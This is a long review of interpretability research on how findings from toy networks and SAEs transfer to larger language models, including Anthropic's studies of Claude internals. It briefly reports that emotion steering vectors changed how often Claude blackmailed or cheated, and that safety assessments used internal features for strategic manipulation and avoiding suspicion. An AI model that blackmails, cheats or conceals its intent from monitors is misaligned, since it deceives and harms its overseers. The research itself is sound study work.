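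Another of Chanin's experiments helps explain why partly random SAEs score so well. Shuffling the dictionary directions of a Gemma SAE, so that each latent had the wrong one, left its probing accuracy at 0.86 and its description score at 0.79. Both tests depend only on when latents are active. Causal editing also uses the directions, and its score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with entirely random weights scored lower than the trained SAE on all three tests (0.74, 0.69 and 0.29), so the tests can distinguish the two. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-decoder SAE does well on probing partly because its encoder, the part that probing measures, is still trained.

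### Networks with a known circuit

Tools that search for circuits also need to be tested on networks whose circuits are known. The usual check is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the network still performs the task. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that the result depends on whether researchers replace the disabled activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and that this choice can reverse the ranking of tools. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuits found also depend on how researchers divide the network into parts and select the connections.

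*Tracr* (2023) introduced a way to compile a human-readable program into a transformer's weights, so the circuit is known exactly. The paper compares interpretability without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at familiar shapes. It also concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations and no superposition.

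Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". During training, the researchers replaced the activation of one part of the circuit with its value on another input, made the same replacement in the program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. They also replaced activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, parts outside the intended circuit still affected the answer.

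On 16 of these networks, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing. ACDC tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal matters, while subnetwork probing learns which parts to switch off. Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of each removal, did poorly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

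This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers built the networks. Subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching both rely on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to match the programs perfectly. They describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a tool that fails on it will not give faithful results on the largest models. But a tool that fails because of small gradients might work well on a language model with larger ones.

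Success on InterpBench is also limited evidence, because each network performs only one task, while a language model's circuits share parameters with many other circuits. Gupta and colleagues propose training networks that contain many circuits, which would make the test more like finding circuits in practice.

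## Simplified copies of a network on unfamiliar inputs

A claim about a network's mechanism can fail to transfer even within that network, when researchers test it on some inputs and rely on it for others. Studying a frontier model directly does not remove this problem, because users send it many kinds of input that no researcher has examined.

Researchers usually explain a network by simplifying it. They plot its activations along a few main directions, or group similar activations, and then describe the pattern. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested such simplifications by replacing part of a network with its simplified version and checking whether the resulting copy still made the same predictions as the original.

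### Matching brackets

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. Each transformer had two layers, one attention head per layer, and a width of 32. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. In the trained networks, the first head seemed to compute how deeply each position is nested, and the second seemed to find the latest opening bracket at the same depth.

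The researchers simplified the second head in three ways:

- Dimension reduction keeps only the directions along which the head's keys and queries vary most.
- Clustering replaces each key and query with the average of a group of similar ones.
- One-hot attention gives all of the head's attention to the best-matching position.

They used 1,000 training strings to find the directions and clusters, whereas one-hot attention needs no data.

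A copy that kept only 4 of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the copy often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering had a similar effect. Anyone relying on these copies would have underestimated how well the network generalises. The familiar strings were also shorter, but the copies diverged on short unfamiliar strings too, so length alone does not explain the difference.

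The version with one-hot attention remained an accurate copy of the original network on new arrangements of brackets, but not on deeper nesting. On the more deeply nested strings, the original predicted about 75% of closing brackets correctly, and the copy did slightly better. The original often gave the most attention to the right bracket but also gave some to others, which apparently caused errors that the simplification removed. Researchers relying on this copy would have overestimated the network, even though the copy had passed the test on new arrangements.

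### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the dimension-reduction test on four-layer transformers that predict the next character in computer code. They trained the networks on about 200,000 Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified copies matched the originals' predictions more often on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP or Go.

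The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. It was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. In the worst case, reducing a head that resembled an induction head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. A researcher with only the Java result would have noticed that the copy was poor, but not how much worse it was in unfamiliar languages.

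Some unfamiliar inputs caused no extra disagreement. Java functions with deeper nesting produced no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code helps predict the type of bracket. Networks that translated instructions into commands showed no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences.

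### Rare inputs and average agreement

The bracket networks show that a simplified copy can fit closely and still leave out something important. Their keys and queries strongly represented whether a depth was odd or even, and more weakly the exact depth. The low-dimensional copies kept the odd–even distinction but lost some of the information about exact depth. In the string "([{", the brackets are at depths 1, 2 and 3, so a copy that distinguishes only odd from even can't distinguish the first bracket from the third.

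Dimension reduction also tends to discard rare features. If a feature equals 1 on a fraction p of inputs and 0 on the rest, its variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a feature present on half of all inputs and about 0.0001 for one present on one input in 10,000. If the network represents both equally strongly, the rare feature contributes about 1/2,500 as much variance. The method will discard the rare feature first, even if that feature completely determines the output whenever it is present.

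Testing on a random sample may not reveal what a simplified copy has lost. If a type of input occurs once in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing none. A copy that is wrong on every input of that type can still agree with the original network 99.99% of the time. Inputs outside the validation domain are a harder problem, because average agreement within that domain doesn't limit the error elsewhere. The same applies to the replacement models that Anthropic uses to study Claude.

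SAEs also depend on their training data. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs and transcoders on activations from familiar text. Transcoders are similar to SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output from its input. On other text, such as financial filings or prompts designed to cause false answers, the language model's activations varied along different directions, which the learned dictionaries covered less well.

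Refitting the dictionary to about 2,000 activations from the new text helped. For a GPT-2 transcoder, replacing the real activations with reconstructions changed the language model's loss by 0.047 before refitting and 0.001 after. For an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, the change only fell from 0.065 to 0.060. Refitting requires samples of the new inputs, so it cannot help with inputs that nobody has anticipated. When Lim and colleagues rotated the GPT-2 dictionary onto the main directions without refitting it, removing the most important features had less effect on the output than before (0.44 on their scale, down from 0.74), so covering those directions was not enough.

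### Circuits that explain only part of a task

In larger language models, a circuit may explain one version of a task but not another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks. They varied each task's wording, complexity or subject matter, searched for a circuit on one variant and tested it on another. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither direction for 7.

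One task gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, where 1 means it matches the full model. By contrast, circuits for completing a repeated sequence, the task associated with induction heads, transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of task variants.

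A circuit can also score well on average while combining several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao searched for one circuit on an equal mix of addition and box questions, and the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. These scores matched or exceeded those of the circuits found on each task separately, although the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit consisted mostly of parts from the two separate ones.

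Scores on the original data are also an unreliable way to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size found by the same search method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, the circuit that scored higher on a standard measure of faithfulness performed worse on held-out inputs. The rate depended on the search method and on how the researchers disabled the rest of the network.

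### Forecasts from familiar inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) obtained more encouraging results in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, where they tried to predict which general rule a network would follow. They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the nesting rule also requires every bracket to open before it closes. The string "())(" satisfies only the counting rule, and the training data contained no such strings.

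Every network was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their answers differed on 1,000 strings like "())(". Some accepted all of them and others rejected nearly all. Eighteen one-layer networks classified these strings by their first bracket alone, although they did not use that rule on familiar strings. *Position* (2026) recommends tests of this kind, in which the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts fail.

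The researchers looked for attention heads that tracked nesting on familiar strings. Such a head separates positions where closing brackets have so far outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of all the networks in this group that rejected most of the new strings, 68% had such a head.

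A network's training settings were often a better guide than its attention patterns. Li and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out networks, a formula based only on depth, number of heads and weight decay scored 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the presence of a nesting head. On held-out networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that the formula had not been fitted to, the formula scored 0.54 and the nesting head scored 0.73. The attention patterns were therefore most useful for networks unlike those already tested.

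A second experiment used 79 six-layer transformers that turn statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a network could have learned to move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't", instead. Of the networks with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% mostly used the correct rule. The published figures imply that about two-thirds of all 79 did, so finding such a head only modestly improved predictions of which rule a network would use.

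### When prediction and causation come apart

Li and colleagues argue that an attention pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. They made every head in the bracket networks spread its attention evenly. In some networks with heads that tracked nesting, this made the network follow the nesting rule more closely, so those heads had apparently been weakening that behaviour.

However, the researchers had identified the heads in this comparison by their behaviour on the new strings. A forecast has to be based on familiar strings, and when the researchers used those to identify the heads, spreading the attention evenly tended to weaken the nesting rule. The question experiment supports their argument more clearly, because removing the attention patterns of the predictive heads changed performance on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

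The bracket experiment also showed a weakness in ablation. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unimportant on the tested inputs may matter a great deal on others.

### Checking the mechanism on each new input

Causal evidence was more useful in a study of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether the model would answer correctly after they changed details that should not affect the answer. They tested five tasks with two changes each.

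Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses a mechanism that researchers have already identified. In one task, the model has to name the country of a given city:

1. On familiar prompts, the researchers use causal interventions to find the directions in the model's activations that carry the country.
2. They run the model on a new prompt and record its answer and the values along those directions.
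3. They copy these values into the model's activations on familiar prompts that it answered correctly.
4. If the model now gives the answer it gave to the new prompt, they predict that this answer is correct.

If the copied values produce the same answer in many different prompts, the answer probably came from the known mechanism and not from something specific to one prompt.

They compared this method with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers. The table gives AUROC scores for one change to each task:

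| Task and change | Probe, familiar inputs | Probe, changed inputs | Best confidence score, changed inputs | Counterfactual simulation, changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency symbol | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name appears only once? Chinese names | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Which country is a city in? All examples from Suriname | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
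| Multiple-choice questions, with a misleading extra option | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Withholding knowledge of Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. This advantage was not apparent on familiar inputs, where the probe did better on prices and on withholding knowledge.

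Small changes to the inputs could also hide the difference between confidence and counterfactual simulation. When the example cities in the prompt were all in Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and both methods scored 0.93. When the cities were all in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. Confidence then scored 0.74, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

Causal testing explains part of this success. Many internal features predicted correct answers on familiar inputs, but only a few, all with causal effects on the answer, still did on changed inputs. However, some directions in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it answers correctly.

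The other difference from the simplified bracket networks is that Huang and colleagues run the model on each new input to check whether the mechanism still works, rather than assuming that it does. This is easier than true extrapolation, and the method can flag a doubtful answer but cannot predict which kinds of input will cause errors. Li and colleagues do make predictions in advance, but they knew what the new inputs would be and which rules the networks might follow. They also had hundreds of comparable networks, which nobody has for a frontier model.

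Counterfactual simulation also depends on knowing the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer, and the method had little advantage over using the model's confidence. This limitation is more serious for harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In the first tests, on a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method tests a mechanism. To use counterfactual simulation, researchers would first have to find out how the model solves such problems.

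## What has been measured inside production models

Some researchers can examine commercial models directly instead of extrapolating from smaller networks. Most published work of this kind comes from Anthropic, which studies its own Claude models.

### How old the studied models are

Anthropic's early SAE results came from a one-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on large models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* showed in May 2024 that SAEs could find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic had released eleven weeks earlier. Several studies of newer models followed.

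| Model | Introduced | What researchers studied | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | SAE features | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Attribution graphs | March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Emotion concepts | April 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some work on Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | September 2025 (Opus 4.5: November 2025) | Concepts the model can report | July 2026 |
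| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | SAE features, for a safety assessment | April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Model internals, for a safety assessment | September 2026 |

The gap between a model's release and the detailed study of it grew from under three months to about nine months. The emotion study describes Sonnet 4.5 as a frontier model when it was studied. Five days after that study appeared, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. By December 2026, Sonnet 4.5 was more than a year old and well behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

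System cards, the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with new models, provide this evidence with much less delay. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used attribution graphs, SAE features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) to investigate the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through that model's layers, with features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one version before Fable 5.2, also includes a section on the model's internals. Direct inspection therefore covers models released within a few months of the strongest public ones. But these analyses are meant to assess one model's safety, not to test whether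 findings from toy networks hold in it.

Other developers have published less about their largest models. In 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, which was then more than a year old. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, covers Google DeepMind's Gemma models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All are open-weight models, and none is its developer's most capable.

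### From a prompt to an attribution graph

SAEs show which features are active but not how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to trace those steps, and Lindsey and colleagues then applied the graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method starts with a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the model's vector at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

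a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

where x(ℓ) is the model's vector, a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, E and D are learned matrices, and ŷ(ℓ) approximates the MLP's real output. Training minimises the squared error across all layers, plus a penalty for using many features. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token.

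The researchers then choose a single prompt, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They run Haiku on the prompt and fix every attention pattern at the values they observe. They also add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation, so the resulting "local replacement model" must give exactly the same output as Haiku on this prompt.

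With attention fixed, the total input to each feature is a sum. Each earlier feature contributes its activity multiplied by the weight connecting the two. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The attribution graph maps these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the added corrections, called error nodes.

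Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. They then label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group related features by hand.

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, so the model seems to use both a two-step route and a shortcut.

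These findings describe the replacement model, so the last step was to test them by intervening in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, as expected from the graph. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

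### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues took their published examples from the roughly one quarter of prompts that the method explained satisfactorily, and even successful graphs have gaps. For one representative prompt on an 18-layer research model, 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. Researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt.

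Without the corrections, the transcoder is a much poorer substitute. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder and let errors accumulate, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

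Interventions agree with the graphs fairly well over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first. In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the 18-layer model and to its local replacement, then compared the effects. The cosine similarity was about 0.6 to 0.8 one layer later, but agreement got much worse over further layers. They conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

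Part of this agreement is also guaranteed. The researchers kept attention fixed during an intervention and held the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects within that range had to match the graph. The informative results are the indirect effects in later layers and the changes in the model's output. The researchers usually chose the layer with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well beyond their normal activity. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, they needed about four times the normal activity of the "synonym" features. However, they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

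Many of these checks used the 18-layer model, so relying on them for Haiku means assuming that results from a small network transfer to a larger one. The available comparison is not reassuring, because transcoder reconstruction error was 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features.

Unusual inputs are also hard to analyze. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work, which often concerns deliberately unusual inputs.

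The labels given to features can also be misleading. In a preliminary note from May 2026, researchers at Anthropic examined two features that both seemed to represent "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was about the codes programmers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green. The researchers saw the difference only when they looked at which later features each one was connected to.

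### Emotions and concepts that Claude can report

The two detailed studies from 2026 used simpler ways to find directions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text.

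To test whether these vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Helping to defraud elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation without intervention had predicted the model's preferences. The vectors also affected how often the model used blackmail or cheated on tasks, though the researchers do not claim that it feels anything.

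*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for concepts that Claude could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and later ones:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the model's output matrix by J(ℓ) gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging over many texts picks out directions that make a word more likely in general, not just in one context.

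When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping the "Soccer" and "Rugby" components of the activations made the model answer "Rugby" instead. The researchers then split separately measured concept vectors into a part built from 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The first part had only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5% of trials, and that rate fell to zero when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

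A direct comparison inside Claude, with the rest of the concept vector as a control, provides good evidence that a small part of the model's activations controls what it can report. The researchers ran most of the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and confirmed the key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

### Ideas from toy models: assumed, tested or absent

All these methods assume that models represent concepts as directions, and several also assume superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* presents both as hypotheses that make dictionary learning a natural choice. It trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, but the rest might not fit the two assumptions. The earlier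 experiments with partly random SAEs also showed that a dictionary can score well on several standard tests without containing a model's own features.

The newer tools have the same limitation. Averaging the activations for one emotion and subtracting the overall average produces a vector even if the model does not store emotions as directions. The Jacobian lens produces more vectors than the model has dimensions because the model's vocabulary is larger than its width. The study suggests that these vectors are a subset of the model's features under the superposition hypothesis, but this is an interpretation, not a test result. The interventions are better evidence because they could have failed. They show that certain directions affect behaviour as predicted, but not that the model represents everything as directions or has more features than dimensions.

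Ameisen and colleagues came closer to testing a prediction of superposition by looking for interference weights, the accidental connections seen in the toy autoencoder. They sampled 1,000 features from the 18-layer model's transcoder and examined their connections over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive connections, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in those tokens. This fits the toy account, but the sample may have missed the texts in which those connections matter. The connections also belong to the transcoder, so the model itself might not have them.

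Attribution graphs are less informative about induction heads than the older methods are. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer but does not show why the model attended to it, because the method takes attention patterns as given. In two-layer networks, researchers explained induction heads by working out how the attention pattern forms. Haiku may well use an induction head here, but its attribution graph cannot confirm it.

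Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku, a production model, can plan a rhyme before it writes a line of poetry. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that ended in "habit". When the researchers inserted features for a chosen word in 25 other poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they investigated, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the transcoder may lack the necessary features.

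Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active in translations of the same paragraphs and found more overlap between languages in Haiku than in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for pairs of languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller model alone would have underestimated how much Haiku's features overlap between languages.

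Researchers could hardly have predicted these results from toy networks, which are not trained on poems, translations or stories about people. The July study also took its hypothesis from outside toy-model research, drawing on global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it.

### Who can check the results

Claude's weights are closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments or try the same interventions on other prompts. Anthropic also withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons. Without the size, outsiders cannot use the results to see how a property changes with parameter count or width.

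Outsiders can influence a study if the developer cooperates. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey about the July study, which changed partly in response. In a collection of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, an online article, also reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications are evidence that the findings are not peculiar to Claude, but they cannot reveal a mistake in the original measurements, because a result can hold in one model and not in another.

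Cost is another obstacle, even with open weights. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and that the 9-billion-parameter version, with a larger dictionary and more training text, would take about 3,844 hours. University groups can afford the first and perhaps the second, but training one for the largest open models would cost much more.

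The measurements closest to the frontier come mostly from the companies that build the models. These companies choose which models and prompts to study and which results to publish. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. Their results are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist in Claude, but they are not good evidence of how common those mechanisms are or how often predictions from smaller networks would have failed.

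## The objection that toy evidence is either unsafe or unnecessary

Researchers learned that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. They examined Haiku itself and did not extrapolate from a smaller network. This suggests a general objection to toy evidence. Researchers can't know whether a toy network resembles a frontier model unless they can examine the frontier model, and if they can examine it, they don't need the toy network to learn how it works. Philosophers of biology have long debated the same objection to experiments on animals.

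### The extrapolator's circle

The philosophers LaFollette and Shanks pressed this objection in the 1990s, and Daniel Steel named it the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Applied to neural networks, it runs as follows:

1. A finding from a toy network justifies a claim about a frontier model only if the two are alike in the respects that produce the behaviour.
2. To know that they are alike in those respects, researchers must already know how the frontier model produces the behaviour.
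3. Researchers who already know this don't need the toy.
4. Evidence from the toy is therefore either unsafe, because nobody has established the likeness, or unnecessary.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) illustrates the circle with a simple chain. Suppose X causes Y through Z in one population. To learn whether X also causes Y in a second population, researchers might check whether X leads to Z and Z leads to Y there. But once they have confirmed both steps, they know that X causes Y without evidence from the first population. Similarly, a researcher who has found both heads of an induction circuit in a large model and confirmed their effects by ablation no longer needs the two-layer network as evidence.

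Two systems can behave similarly without being alike in the way the first premise requires. Pigs, rats and humans can all break down phenol, for example, but humans process about 80% of it by attaching sulphate and rats about 45%, while pigs rely almost entirely on a different reaction. Small networks that add perfectly modulo 59 also differ in the algorithms they use.

One response to the circle is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to doubt it, an approach Steel calls simple induction. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when researchers know least, because they then know of the fewest differences between the two systems.

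### Steel's reply

Steel rejects the second premise, arguing that researchers can learn enough about the target by comparing it with the model only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. The main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which also causes it. Deliberately exposing people would have been unethical, so researchers needed another way to find out whether humans respond more like rats or like mice.

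Researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the product attached to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better model for humans, although nobody had traced the whole process in a living person.

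This comparison is most efficient at a bottleneck, a late stage through which every effect of the cause must pass. If the effect reaches the bottleneck in the target, no earlier difference has blocked it, so researchers don't have to examine the earlier stages.

*Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) sets out the conditions under which Steel's inference is valid. The routes from cause to effect in the model must not work against each other, and the mechanism must work in at least some members of the target population. When both conditions hold, researchers can still infer only that the cause promotes the effect in the target, not how strongly. Even a ship's water resistance is not simply 100 times that of its 1:100 model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains.

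### Does the reply work for networks?

The experiment on months in Llama-3.1-8B closely fits Steel's method. Feucht and colleagues examined the one stage at which the toy network's algorithm would differ from ordinary addition, and found the full sum there. This partial knowledge of the target was enough to reject the transfer, so they didn't need to know how the model then converts the sum into a month.

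Confirming a transfer this way is harder because transformers have few useful bottlenecks. Every part adds to a running total, so information can bypass any particular head or MLP, as it seems to when Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" without going through "Texas". The complete set of vectors after a layer is a true bottleneck, but it contains everything later layers will use, so finding an effect there reveals little about how it arose.

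Networks also often violate the condition about opposing routes. Heads that suppress repeated words improved name completion in the Pythia models but worsened it in GPT-2's circuit. When some parts raise an output and others lower it, a part's effect in a toy model may not even predict the direction of its effect in another network.

Russo adds that even a successful comparison shows only that X causes Y in the target, not how. That is enough to decide whether to limit aflatoxin in food, but not to support a claim about mechanism.

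Steel's method also requires researchers to know where differences are likely. Toxicologists had evidence from several species that metabolism varies. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, collected comparable evidence for transformers by training language models of 26 designs from different random seeds. They trained the two-, four- and eight-layer designs 50 times each and the 12-layer designs five times each. For every attention head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged the similarity over all copies.

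In one eight-layer design, the average was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. This suggests checking the middle layers first when comparing a toy with a larger model. But the networks had only 7 million to 124 million parameters, and the researchers compared each with copies of the same design, so using the result to decide where to look in a frontier model is itself an extrapolation.

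Whether the target exists yet matters even more. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an effect that has already occurred, as with aflatoxin, from predicting the effect of something nobody has tried. Suppose a government plans to hand out mosquito nets in a region that has never had them. Existing data from the region can't show whether people will sleep under the nets or use them for fishing. Steel's method has the same limit when the target is a model nobody has trained yet. The method works better for an existing model than it does in medicine, at least for researchers with access to the weights, because they can intervene on any part of the model without harming a patient.

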